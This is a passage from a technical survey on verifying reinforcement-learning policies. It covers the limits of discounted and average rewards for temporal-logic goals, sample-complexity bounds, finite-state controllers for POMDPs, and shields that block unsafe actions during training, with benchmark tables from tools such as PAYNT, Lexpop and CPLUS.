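A policy that maximises the reward does not always maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, gives the right policy for "eventually reach the goal" under all transition probabilities. Suppose a quick route reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot stuck forever. A slow route succeeds with probability 0.001 at each step and never gets stuck, so it eventually succeeds with certainty. With a reward of 1 at the goal and $\gamma = 0.99$, the quick route has a value of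 0.9 and the slow one only 0.09. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999 increases the slow route's value to 0.909, just above the quick route's. But if the slow route succeeds with probability 0.0001 per step, its value falls to 0.5, so the quick route again has the higher value. Any fixed discount factor fails in this way if the slow route's success probability is low enough.

The long-run average reward avoids this problem for reaching a goal and for avoiding a crash. If the robot earns 1 on every step after reaching the goal, its expected long-run average equals the probability of reaching it. The office requirement is harder because a robot that visits the offices once every million steps satisfies it as fully as one that visits them far more often, but an average reward favours the more frequent visitor. Alur and colleagues prove that no fixed automaton with average rewards handles "infinitely often"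 correctly in every MDP.

Some methods preserve the optimum under assumptions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) presents a model-free algorithm that learns optimal policies for temporal-logic goals on the combined states, but its proof requires discrete states and actions. Preserving the optimum also does not establish how many samples are enough, which is the number the impossibility results concern.

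### A leak that training misses

The rover's choice between two loops showed that a fixed number of trials can miss a tiny risk, and a second example shows how easily. Suppose that one of two pumps never leaks and the other leaks with probability one in a million per step, which destroys the rover. The probability of an eventual crash is 0 with the good pump and 1 with the bad one, but 10,000 steps on the bad pump reveal the leak with probability

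$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

Discounted reward barely reflects the difference. If the rover receives a reward of 1 for each step it survives and $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected total is 100 with the good pump and 99.99 with the bad one. A policy can therefore be within 0.01% of the optimal reward and still be certain to crash eventually. Alur and colleagues prove that this limitation is general. For any translation of safety into discounted reward that a program can simulate without knowing the probabilities, a policy that is near-optimal for the reward can fail to be near-optimal for safety.

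Yang and colleagues use a pair of twin environments to prove that the problem lies in the requirement and not in any particular algorithm. Applied to the pumps, the argument compares a world where the first pump leaks with one where the second does. Before any leak occurs, the data look the same in both worlds, so the algorithm's choice is right at most half the time in at least one of them. To choose correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$ in both, the algorithm needs at least

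$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

steps, where $p$ is the leak probability. For one in a million and $\delta = 5\%$, this is about 2.3 million steps. For one in a billion, it is 2.3 billion.

The argument extends to every temporal-logic formula that a fixed number of steps cannot decide, because each has a run whose outcome stays undecided however many steps are observed. A robot can violate "never crash" after a billion safe steps, or satisfy "eventually reach the goal" after a billion steps without reaching it. Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms on a version of the twin environments, with $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of steps needed for a 90% chance of a good policy rose steeply as $p$ fell.

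The result shows that no sample size works for every environment with a given number of states and actions, but it does not mean that training usually fails. A particular rover may learn a perfect policy in an afternoon, though the algorithm cannot certify that policy without further information.

The difficulty remains even when the policy is fixed. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) ask whether samples can show that a given policy reaches its target with probability 1. They look for a proof that assigns each state a non-negative number, which must fall on average by at least a fixed amount with every step outside the target. The number cannot keep falling forever without becoming negative, so the run must reach the target with probability 1.

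The expected number of remaining steps has this property. On the rover's long route, it is 2.22 at the start and 1.11 at the halfway point. After one step from the start, its average is 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 2.22 = 1.22, one less than at the start. This proves that every trip ends, but not that it ends at the goal. When the probabilities are unknown, Akshay and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn such a certificate, or even check a proposed one, from a number of samples that depends only on the numbers of states and actions and the required confidence. This is because the one transition that leads to the target may be too rare to appear in the samples.

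### Changing the question

The impossibility no longer holds for the pumps when the time is limited, as with the two loops. Wang and colleagues limit the number of steps and test whether any policy satisfies a requirement within that limit with a probability above a given threshold. Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each action's success probability and favours actions whose intervals have high upper limits. It stops when the intervals show whether the best policy's probability is above or below the threshold. It therefore has to assume that this probability does not exactly equal the threshold, and the test can take very long if the two are close.

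Another option is a best-effort guarantee, where the algorithm returns a policy when its time runs out, along with a bound on how far that policy is from optimal. Yang and colleagues point out that this bound can be 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) derives a guarantee of a different property, mean-square stability, from a finite number of recorded runs of fixed length, without a model. This means roughly that the average squared deviation from a desired state falls to zero over time. A robot can satisfy this condition and still hit an obstacle on its way to that state.

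### What extra knowledge buys

PAC guarantees for unlimited time become possible if the engineer knows how quickly runs settle down. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) measures this with a recurrence time $T$. Within $T$ steps, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a run has entered a group of states that it will never leave and has visited each of them twice. From then on, it only revisits those states.

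Their algorithm needs $T$ as an input. It records how often each action leads to each next state and assumes that any action with too few samples is certain to succeed. The best policy in this optimistic model therefore tries these actions until none is left within $T$ steps of the start. The number of samples needed grows only polynomially with $T$ and the size of the model.

A polynomial sample bound can still be very large. Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a tiny grid where a robot has to visit two cells repeatedly while avoiding a trap. The combined model had 12 states and 4 actions, with $T = 19$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 90% confidence, their formula requires about 71 million samples for each state and action, or up to 3.4 billion in total. Even then, it guarantees only that the policy's success probability is within 0.3 of the optimum. Training took about 40 minutes,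 and every policy they observed was optimal, so the bound is very loose.

An engineer who does not know $T$ can calculate an upper limit from the smallest nonzero transition probability, $p_{\min}$. On the same grid, $p_{\min}$ is 0.2 and the limit is about 22 billion steps instead of 19. The limit is so high because it must also hold in an environment where the robot can progress only by taking the least likely transition 12 times in a row.

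The certificates of Akshay and colleagues also become learnable when $p_{\min}$ is known. Their method estimates the transition probabilities and calculates the expected number of remaining steps in the estimated model. They prove that these numbers are also a valid certificate for the true model if the estimates are accurate enough. Their bound on the number of samples grows exponentially with the distance to the target. For the rover's long route, with $p_{\min} = 0.005$, the condition known in advance requires the total error in the probabilities to be below about 0.000003. Once the certificate has been calculated, its values turn out to be at most 2.22, so an error of up to 0.45 is acceptable. The certificate was valid for the true model on all seven of their test models, although three of them failed even this looser condition.

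The value of $p_{\min}$ has to come from outside the data, for example from a manufacturer's failure statistics. If an engineer sets it to one in a thousand but the pump leaks once in a million steps, the proof no longer applies, and the training data may not reveal the mistake.

The guessing algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues does not need this assumption. In stage $k$, it sets its guess for $p_{\min}$, the permitted error and the permitted failure probability to $1/2^k$ each. Someone who knows the rover's true probabilities can calculate that the guess is low enough from stage 8, because 1/256 is below the smallest of them, 0.005. By then the permitted error is also smaller than the 1.6-percentage-point gap between the two routes, so only the long route counts as near-optimal. The failure probabilities from stage 8 onwards add up to less than 0.8%, so the algorithm very probably outputs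 the long route in all of those stages.

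## How can a controller be verified when the robot cannot see its full state?

The exact checks described so far assume that the controller can read the current state. When an obstacle is out of range, a drone has only its sensor readings, and a single reading is often not enough to choose an action. Its controller therefore needs memory, which the model checker must also analyse.

### Beliefs

In a POMDP, a function $O$ gives the observation for each state. Several states can share an observation, so the robot has to rely on its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far.

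A belief condenses the history into a probability for each state. If a robot with belief $b$ takes action $a$ and then observes $z$, its new belief in each state $s'$ that produces $z$ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_s b(s)\,P(s,a,s')}{\sum_s \sum_{s'':\,O(s'')=z} b(s)\,P(s,a,s'')},$$

and its belief in every other state is 0. The numerator is the probability of arriving in $s'$, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

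*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) includes a card game among its test tasks. One card is missing from a deck of three. The player repeatedly draws a card, looks at it and puts it back, then guesses which card is missing. At first, each card is missing with probability 1/3. After the player draws card 1, the probabilities are 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Drawing card 1 again doesn't change them, because this draw is equally likely whichever of the other two cards is missing. Drawing card 2 shows that card 3 is missing. Only seven such sets of probabilities, called beliefs, can occur in the game.

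In a variant of the game, the deck contains an extra copy of one card. Each draw of card 1 doubles the odds that card 1 is the duplicate, so the probability is 50% after one draw and 67% after two. Further draws can keep changing it indefinitely, so the model has infinitely many beliefs even though it is still tiny. In versions of both games where the player is forced to guess with probability 0.05 at each step, Storm generated 32 beliefs for the missing-card game and 47,908 for the duplicate-card game.

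Treating each belief as a state turns a POMDP into a fully observable MDP, usually an infinite one. A tool that explores this MDP has to stop somewhere and estimate the values of the beliefs it hasn't explored.

### A controller with four memory nodes

A finite-state controller uses a finite set of memory nodes instead of beliefs. It has a starting node and two tables. For each node and observation, one table gives the action, or a probability for each action, and the other gives the next node.

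Chakraborty and colleagues demonstrate such a controller on a grid with four columns and three rows. The robot starts at the left end of the middle row and must never enter a red cell or leave the grid. It sees only the colour of its cell, and the whole middle row looks the same to it. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. At the right end of the row, the robot can move safely up and down between a grey cell and a blue one.

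A deterministic controller without memory has to make the same move in every grey cell. If it always goes right, the robot eventually leaves the grid. The four-node controller goes right in each of its first three nodes, then stays in the fourth, where it goes up from grey cells and down from blue ones. It cannot detect whether a move has failed, so it only counts attempts. All three moves succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and from then on the robot is safe forever. Any run with a slip counts as a failure, because the robot then starts going up before it reaches the last column. A fourth attempt would be worse, because the robot would then be outside the grid with probability 0.66 and in the last column with probability only 0.29.

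To check a controller, a model checker pairs each state $s$ with each memory node $n$. With $z = O(s)$, the probability of moving from one pair to another is

$$P\big((s,n),(s',n')\big) = \eta(n' \mid n,z) \sum_a \delta(a \mid n,z)\, P(s,a,s'),$$

where $\delta$ is the table of actions and $\eta$ the table of next nodes. The pairs form an ordinary Markov chain. The grid has 12 cells and the controller has four nodes, so there are at most 48 pairs inside the grid. In general, the number of pairs is the number of states times the number of nodes, and a model checker can solve the chain in time polynomial in that product.

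### No algorithm covers all policies

The question is much harder when it covers every possible policy. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy stays safe forever with a probability above a given threshold. Roughly, a POMDP can be built so that the robot's actions encode the steps of a computer program and hidden random checks penalize mistakes. A policy then exceeds the threshold only if the program halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

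Chakraborty and colleagues nevertheless prove that if any policy exceeds the threshold, some finite-state controller does too. Their proof defines a belief as secure if the robot can stay safe from it with certainty, for example when it knows that it is in the blue cell. From any other belief, every policy has at least a fixed small chance of failing within as many steps as the model has states. A robot that never reaches a secure belief therefore eventually fails with probability 1. So a policy that exceeds the threshold must reach a secure belief with probability above the threshold within some finite number of steps. A controller can memorise the history for that many steps and then switch to a finite-memory policy that stays safe.

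In principle, a program could therefore list all controllers in order of size and check each one. It will find a suitable controller if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever. No algorithm can compute, for every POMDP, a size at which the program can safely stop, because such a limit would make the question decidable.

With a fixed number of memory nodes, the search is finite, but finding a deterministic controller of a given size is still NP-complete (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025, *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*). A proposed controller is quick to check, but all known methods for finding one take exponential time in the worst case.

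### Searching controllers of a fixed size

PAYNT, a synthesis tool built on Storm, checks sets of controllers together. A controller must treat states with the same memory and observation alike. PAYNT first ignores this rule and lets each state have its own action, which gives an ordinary MDP. The best value in this MDP is an upper bound for every controller in the set, so if it is below the threshold, PAYNT can discard the whole set after one computation. Otherwise it splits the set, for example by the action the controllers take on one observation, and repeats the check on each part.

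Heck and colleagues developed an alternative called SMPMC, which connects Storm to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions. Z3 fixes the controller's choices one at a time, and Storm checks whether the remaining choices can reach the threshold. In their example, a beetle crosses a grid with tiles of four colours and must move in the same direction on all tiles of one colour. Suppose Z3 has fixed north on yellow, south on red and west on blue. Storm finds that the beetle never reaches its target, whatever it does on green, and that it never gets to a red tile, so the choice for red is irrelevant. Z3 can then exclude all 16 policies that go north on yellow and west on blue, instead of only the four that also go south on red.

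Heck and colleagues tested both tools on refuel and drone, with a time limit of half an hour per task. Each task has one threshold that a controller can meet and another that is meant to be impossible to meet. In the table, "open" means the tool gave no answer in time.

| Task | Memory nodes | Possible controllers | Finds a controller: PAYNT / SMPMC | Proves there is none: PAYNT / SMPMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
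| refuel-06 | 1 | 9 × 10¹³ | 0.6 s / 4.5 s | 1.1 s / 3.6 s |
| refuel-06 | 2 | 4 × 10⁴² | 0.7 s / open | open / open |
| refuel-06 | 3 | 6 × 10⁷⁶ | 11 s / open | open / open |
| drone-4-1 | 1 | 6 × 10¹¹³ | 3.6 s / open | 2.2 s / open |
| drone-4-2 | 1 | 6 × 10²²⁵ | 0.6 s / open | 0.7 s / open |
| drone-8-2 | 1 | 3 × 10⁹⁵⁸ | 13 s / open | open / open |

PAYNT could rule out 10¹¹³ controllers in two seconds because a single bound can eliminate an enormous set. But on refuel-06, which has only 208 states, neither PAYNT nor SMPMC could prove that no controller exists once one memory node was added. Of all 106 tasks that required such a proof, SMPMC solved 88 and PAYNT solved 86.

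A search for controllers leaves open whether a better one exists. Exploring beliefs can sometimes settle this, because it gives an upper bound that covers all policies, regardless of memory. Bork and colleagues computed a best value of 0.67 for refuel-06, so adding memory nodes cannot raise the rover's probability of reaching its target above 0.67. Their bounds for drone-4-1, 0.84 and 0.96, leave a gap in which a better controller may or may not exist.

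SMPMC can also restrict the form of the controller. Heck and colleagues looked for memoryless policies that can be written as a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no comparisons with an action at the end of each branch. Such a tree is much easier to read than a table with hundreds of rows. For refuel-06, the smallest tree that meets the threshold has 11 nodes, made up of five comparisons and six actions. SMPMC found it in 39 seconds and took 80 seconds to prove that nine nodes are not enough.

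The drone tasks remained mostly unresolved. On drone-4-1, both SMPMC and PAYNT proved that no tree with up to five nodes meets the threshold, but neither reached a result for seven or more. On drone-4-2, both ruled out trees with up to three nodes. On drone-8-2, PAYNT ruled out trees with up to three nodes, while SMPMC ruled out only the single-node tree, which would make the drone do the same thing everywhere.

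### From a recurrent network to a finite-state controller

In reinforcement learning, a policy with memory is usually a recurrent network. At each step, the network combines the new observation with a vector from the previous step, then outputs a new vector and the action probabilities. Training adjusts how the network updates this vector, and so determines what information from past observations the vector keeps.

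The method that COOL-MC uses does not work with this kind of memory. It builds the model until no new states appear, but two different histories nearly always leave different vectors in memory, so new pairs of state and memory keep appearing. A vector with 32 entries of 32 bits each can take about 10³⁰⁸ values. Simulated runs can still be used to estimate how often the robot fails.

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by verifying a simpler controller that imitates the network. Their tool, Lexpop, works in three steps.

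Lexpop first trains a recurrent network in a simulator that runs 256 copies of the task at once, with all probabilities taken from the model file. The rewards need not match the property exactly. For tasks where the robot has to reach a target, Lexpop gives a reward of 40 on arrival and no penalty for failure, because penalties made the policies too cautious. It also discounts future rewards, with $\gamma = 0.995$. Training became unstable at 0.999, and the optimal policy changed at 0.99.

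Lexpop then records over a million steps of the trained network and extracts a controller from them, using one of two methods. The first, Alergia, is an established algorithm for learning automata. It arranges the recorded runs in a tree that branches wherever they differ, and merges two points in the tree if a statistical test finds no difference in how the network behaves afterwards. Each group of merged points becomes a memory node. If the network behaves like a finite controller, Alergia converges to that controller as the data grow, but the user cannot easily control the number of nodes.

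The other method, SIG, trains a second network to imitate the first. The second network's memory has to pass through a fixed number of slots, three in most of the experiments. During training, the memory can be a mixture of slots, because the training algorithm needs quantities that change smoothly, but the mixture gradually approaches a single slot. Lexpop then feeds every combination of slot and observation into the network and records the probabilities of the next action and the next slot, which form the two tables of a finite-state controller. SIG has no convergence guarantee.

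In the last step, Storm combines the model and the extracted controller into a Markov chain and computes the chain's value for the original property, without the training rewards or the discount. The result is correct even if the controller imitates the network badly, but it applies only to the controller, not to the network. The network may score higher in simulation, but that score is only an estimate of its performance.

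### What extraction costs

Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a solver that combines PAYNT's search with an exploration of beliefs. Both had about 30 minutes per task. The Lexpop figures are averages of the middle half of ten training runs. The network's figures come from simulation, and all the others are computed from the model. Higher values are better, and negative values are costs.

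| Task | States | SAYNT | Network | Alergia | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
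| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

On the five largest models, Lexpop's extracted controllers were clearly better than SAYNT's. On these models, SAYNT started with a memoryless policy and barely improved it because there were too many beliefs to explore. On rocks-16, Lexpop's best controllers were about 32% worse than SAYNT's. On maze-10, the two were about equal.

Extraction with SIG lost at most about 5% of the network's value. Alergia lost more on the rocks and network tasks, and its controllers had between 4 and 20 nodes on average, which made verification up to six times slower. Even a small loss can matter. An intercept controller with a value of 0.99 lets the other robot escape in one run out of a hundred, so it would fail the version of the task in which Junges and colleagues require certain success.

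A controller with only three memory nodes can still be too large for a person to read. Evade-n17 has about 158,000 observations, so the controller's tables can have up to 474,000 rows. Most of the information is in the current observation, which probably explains why so little memory was enough.

The best possible value for the largest tasks is unknown. Storm's result for drone-2-8-1 proves that a value of about 0.58 is achievable but gives no upper limit, so it is unclear whether the remaining failures are due to the controller or the task. An engineer can still pick the best of the ten extracted controllers without the correction for selection that simulated results would need, because Storm computes each controller's value from the model, with no sampling error.

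### Learning a controller from a planner

Lexpop extracts a controller once and reports its value. CPLUS, developed by Chakraborty and colleagues, starts from a required threshold and uses failed checks to improve the controller. CPLUS uses a planner called DESPOT instead of a trained network. DESPOT receives a history, simulates possible continuations and returns a good next action. A robot could run DESPOT directly, but it would then have to plan at every step and would have no guarantee.

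CPLUS builds the controller with a version of $L^*$, a classic algorithm for learning automata through queries. It fills a table with the planner's actions, using a row for each observation sequence and a column for each possible continuation. If two rows contain the same actions, CPLUS treats their sequences as the same memory node. Storm then checks the resulting controller against the threshold. If the controller fails, Storm returns a set of failing runs whose total probability is too high for the threshold to hold.

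At least one of these runs must contain an action that a good planner would not have chosen. A policy that agreed with the controller on all of them would produce the same failing runs with the same probability, so it would miss the threshold too. CPLUS looks for the first disagreement, adds the continuation from there to its table and builds a new controller.

On the grid with the grey row, CPLUS needed two rounds to meet a threshold of 0.7. The first controller had one node and always moved right. Storm returned a run in which four successful moves to the right take the robot off the grid. This run has probability 0.66, and the threshold allows only 0.3. For the same history, the planner moves right three times and then up, so CPLUS built a four-node controller. Storm computed a probability of 0.729 for it, which meets the threshold but would have fallen short of 0.75. CPLUS reports failure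 when it finds no disagreement with the planner, but this does not prove that the task is impossible.

Any controller that CPLUS returns is correct, because Storm has checked it. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a relative completeness result: CPLUS will find a controller if the planner's answers follow a policy that some finite-state controller can represent and that exceeds the threshold by a margin. The planner maximises discounted reward, so the discount factor must be close enough to 1 for the chosen margin. Chakraborty and colleagues used 0.95 in all their experiments and acknowledge that they did not calculate the resulting margin. At 0.95, a crash 50 steps ahead has less than 8% of the weight of an immediate one. This weakens the completeness result but does not affect the correctness of the controllers CPLUS returns.

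The experiments compared CPLUS with PAYNT and with Storm's own belief exploration, and gave each tool up to ten minutes. The table shows how many tasks each tool solved.

| Tasks | Threshold | CPLUS | PAYNT | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random grids with holes | 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| the same 20 grids | 0.5 | 8 | 19 | 0 |
| 3 hallways | 0.99 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 card games | 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
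| 2 cheese mazes, refuel, rocks | 0.8 (mazes), 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

CPLUS had its largest advantage over PAYNT on tasks where the controller needs a lot of memory. In one hallway, the robot has to go right 50 times and then down. This simple task requires the controller to count, and CPLUS solved it in 139 seconds with a 53-node controller. PAYNT tries controllers in order of size and usually does not get beyond a few nodes.

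On the random grids, PAYNT solved nearly every task in about a hundredth of a second with a single-node controller. Because the robot cannot tell safe cells apart, such a controller always makes the same move, presumably pressing against a wall forever. Because PAYNT succeeded on 19 grids, at least 11 of the 12 that CPLUS missed at the higher threshold must have a solution. Storm's value was 0 on every grid, even after exploring millions of beliefs, because it could not guarantee safety beyond the point where it stopped exploring.

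A threshold of 0.5 is low for refuel. The model is the same size as the version for which Junges and colleagues found a policy that always arrives. Storm reached only 0.72, after exploring 26 million beliefs. None of the tasks had more than 66 observations, whereas Drone-4-1 has 384, and Chakraborty and colleagues say that CPLUS struggles as this number grows.

### One controller for many models

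All these proofs assume a single known model. If the designer knows only that one of several models is correct, the controller has to work in each of them. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, call such a finite set of models a hidden-model POMDP. The models share states, actions and observations but can differ in transition probabilities and rewards. One of them applies for the whole run, and the robot does not know which. The controller's robust value is its value in the model where it performs worst.

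In one small example, a robot has to cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three positions while the wind pushes it south. The robot can sense only whether the obstacle is in its current row. Controllers designed for one position hit the obstacle at least once on average when it is in some other position. A controller with two memory nodes has at most a 2% chance of hitting it in any of the three positions.

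Checking every model separately is slow when there are thousands. Galesloot and colleagues merge the transitions that several models share and build a single MDP from the controller and the whole set. In this MDP, an imaginary opponent chooses which model applies at each step. Because the opponent can switch models during a run, the result may be too pessimistic, but it is a valid lower bound for every model in the set. PAYNT uses such bounds to find the worst model without checking each one.

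The RFPG algorithm improves a controller on its current worst model, looks for the new worst model and repeats. On an obstacle task with 12,000 models, a controller trained on only ten of them had a worst value of −149 on those ten but −220 on the full set. When RFPG had the full set available from the start, its controller's worst value on that set was −206. A guarantee for a sample of the possible models therefore may not hold for the rest.

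Lexpop has a similar loop. It trains the recurrent network on a growing collection of worst models, extracts a controller after each round and uses PAYNT to find the model where that controller does worst. Hudák and colleagues compared it with RFPG, with an hour per run and ten runs per task:

| Task | States | Models | RFPG | Lexpop (SIG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.2 | 294.7 |
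| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −205 | −218 |
| network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.78 |
| avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174 | −163 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228 | −171 |
| moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,114 | −87 |

RFPG was better on the two smallest models. Its updates involve the full state space, and on the drone and moving-obstacle tasks they were so slow that Hudák and colleagues had to limit RFPG to one memory node. The large differences on those tasks are therefore partly due to this limit.

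Extraction loses more in this setting because the network has to store evidence about which model it is in as well as where it is. On avoid-large, the gap between the network and the extracted controller widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues gave the imitating network continuous memory, it matched the original, so the loss came from the limit on memory nodes. Choosing training models at random instead of using the worst ones made learning unstable on the drone task and produced much worse controllers.

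SMPMC can search for decision trees that work in every model of a set, and it solved 77 of 112 such tasks. In one of them, a robot has to collect four rocks on a 6-by-6 grid without knowing where they are. The smallest tree has five nodes and makes the robot visit every cell. It relies on the robot slipping to the left of its direction of travel 10% of the time, which turns its path into a spiral. The proof covers all the rock positions in the set, but the robot slips in the same way in all of them. On a robot that always went straight, the same tree would probably miss some cells.

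## Can unsafe actions be blocked while the robot learns?

A robot that trains on real hardware can take unsafe actions while it learns, and checking the finished policy comes too late to prevent them. A shield can block them during training. An engineer computes the shield from a model of the task before training starts. At each step, it either gives the learning algorithm a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

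*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this idea to reinforcement learning from earlier work on monitors that correct a system's outputs while it runs. It treats safety as a game in which the robot has to avoid failure whatever the environment does. As in Racetrack, the shield has to intervene early, while braking still helps.

### Finding the safe states

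The computation starts with the set of all states that are not failures. It then removes each state in which every action can lead out of the set. Each removal can leave other states without a safe action, so the computation repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. In every remaining state, at least one action is certain to keep the robot in the set, so the robot can avoid failure forever. The shield allows every such action and blocks the rest.

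Suppose a rover drives along a corridor with a charging station at one end. Moving a cell towards the station, moving a cell away and waiting each use one unit of fuel. The rover fails if it runs out anywhere except at the station. The first round removes the states with one unit of fuel and the station two or more cells away. The second removes those with two units and three or more cells to go, and so on. What remains are the states with at least as many units of fuel as cells to the station. For a rover with three units and the station two cells away, the shield works as follows:

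| Cells to station | Fuel | Towards | Wait | Away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| 2 | 2 | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| 1 | 2 | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| 1 | 1 | allowed | blocked | blocked |

In the first row, moving away would leave the rover three cells out with two units, too few to get back.

This shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some risk would remain whatever the robot did afterwards, so it never changes the choices of a perfectly safe policy.

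### What the shield has to know

The calculation requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. It doesn't require the rewards either, and learning those is one reason to use reinforcement learning even when a model is available. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose shield enforces the speed limit and red lights while the learning algorithm learns the driver's preferences.

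But the list of possible transitions must be complete. Suppose the rover's wheels sometimes spin, so that a move uses fuel but the rover stays put, and the engineer left this out of the model. The shield lets the rover wait once in the first row, then sends it back with two units of fuel to cross two cells. If 1% of moves spin, the rover runs out of fuel on about 2% of such trips, which the shield was supposed to make impossible.

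Once the missing transition is added, the shield never lets the rover leave the station. With one unit of fuel and one cell to go, a single spin now strands the rover, so the program removes that state. With two units, a spin leads to the state just removed, so the program removes that one too. This continues for a tank of any size until only the station is left. If the engineer can show that the wheels spin at most once between charges, one spare unit of fuel is enough. The shield then also blocks waiting in the first row.

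If the only requirement is to avoid failure, extra transitions in the model do no harm, since they make the shield more cautious. Carr and colleagues prove this for their hidden-state tasks. One sentence of their paper states the condition the wrong way round, but the formal definition is correct. If the robot must also reach a goal, the model must have exactly the same transitions as the real environment. For example, a stuck door might have a chance of opening at each push in the model, while the real door is locked. The shield would let the robot enter a room whose only exit is that door, because in the model a robot that keeps pushing is certain to get out eventually.

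When the robot cannot see its full state, the shield tracks the set of states the robot might be in and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. To compute such a shield, Junges and colleagues work backwards from the goal. Their program repeatedly looks for simple policies that lead from new sets of states to sets it has already proved safe. This avoids listing billions of sets, but the search can miss some safe ones, and the shield then blocks harmless actions.

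### Allowing a small risk

Many tasks have no perfectly safe policy, as the rover with spinning wheels shows. Probabilistic shields therefore block only actions whose risk is too high. They go back to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) and a 2020 conference paper by Nils Jansen and colleagues.

The simplest shield limits the risk of each step. Suppose a rover can either take a shortcut with a 0.5% chance of crashing or drive without risk. A shield that blocks any action with a risk above 1% allows the shortcut every time the rover faces this choice. The probability of a crash is $1 - 0.995^3$, or 1.49%, over three shortcuts and 39% over a hundred, even though each shortcut is within the 1% limit.

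Jansen's shields use a relative limit. For each action, the shield computes the crash probability $Q$ if the robot takes that action and then drives as safely as possible. It allows the action if $\delta Q \leq V$, where $V$ is the lowest crash probability achievable from the current state and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. For the rover with two routes, $V$ is 0.56% and $Q$ for the short route is 2.04%, so the shield blocks the short route at $\delta = 0.5$ but allows it at $\delta = 0.25$. A rover that always takes the short route crashes in 2.17% of runs, more than twice the 1% limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) note in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such shields don't guarantee any limit on the crash probability over a whole run and that $\delta$ is hard to tune.

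The shield can solve the shortcut problem by recording the risk already taken. It would allow two shortcuts, for a total risk of 0.9975%, and block the rest. But Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can enforce a risk limit over whole runs without interfering with some safe policies.

In their example, the robot moves to one of two states with equal probability, and its probability of failure must not exceed 50%. Each state has one harmless action and one that always leads to failure. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one state, whichever it is, stays within the limit. A shield that permits all such policies has to allow the fatal action in both states, so it also permits a policy that takes it in both and always fails. The robot reaches only one of the two states in any run, so the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other.

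Heck and colleagues therefore look for safe shields that cannot allow any more policies without breaking the limit. In the example, such a shield might allow the fatal action in the first state but never in the second. Their program builds the list of permitted actions from logged runs, or while the robot is operating, and the whole-run limit holds at every stage. In their experiments, this method allowed significantly more than the safe alternatives. A shield built on worst-case assumptions about unseen states allowed no more than a shield for absolute safety. However, the new method can require a very large log to produce a permissive shield.

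*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also limits the probability of failure over a whole run, including during training. It requires a finite MDP whose safety-relevant transition probabilities are known. The shield does not lower the best final reward achievable within the limit. A per-run limit still permits failures during training. At 1% per run, 5,000 training runs can include about 50 crashes.

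Two other methods learn the risk instead of requiring a full model, which weakens the guarantee. *ProSh* (2025) adds the remaining risk allowance to the state, but the limit holds only as far as a learned risk estimate is accurate, and that estimate is likely to be worst early in training, when the robot needs the shield most. The theory also focuses on deterministic environments. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether a whole multi-step manoeuvre will end safely, whereas earlier shields of this type looked one or a few steps ahead. In experiments on navigation tasks in a simulated city, training became considerably safer and task performance stayed about the same, but these results do not bound the risk of a run.

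### Results on the hidden-state grid tasks

Carr and colleagues tested absolute shields on the six grid tasks in 2022. Computing a shield took between 2 seconds for obstacle and 167 seconds for avoid. They trained policies for 5,000 runs per task with REINFORCE, a basic policy optimisation method. The table gives the number of runs with a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks:

| Training | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
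|---|---|---|
| no shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
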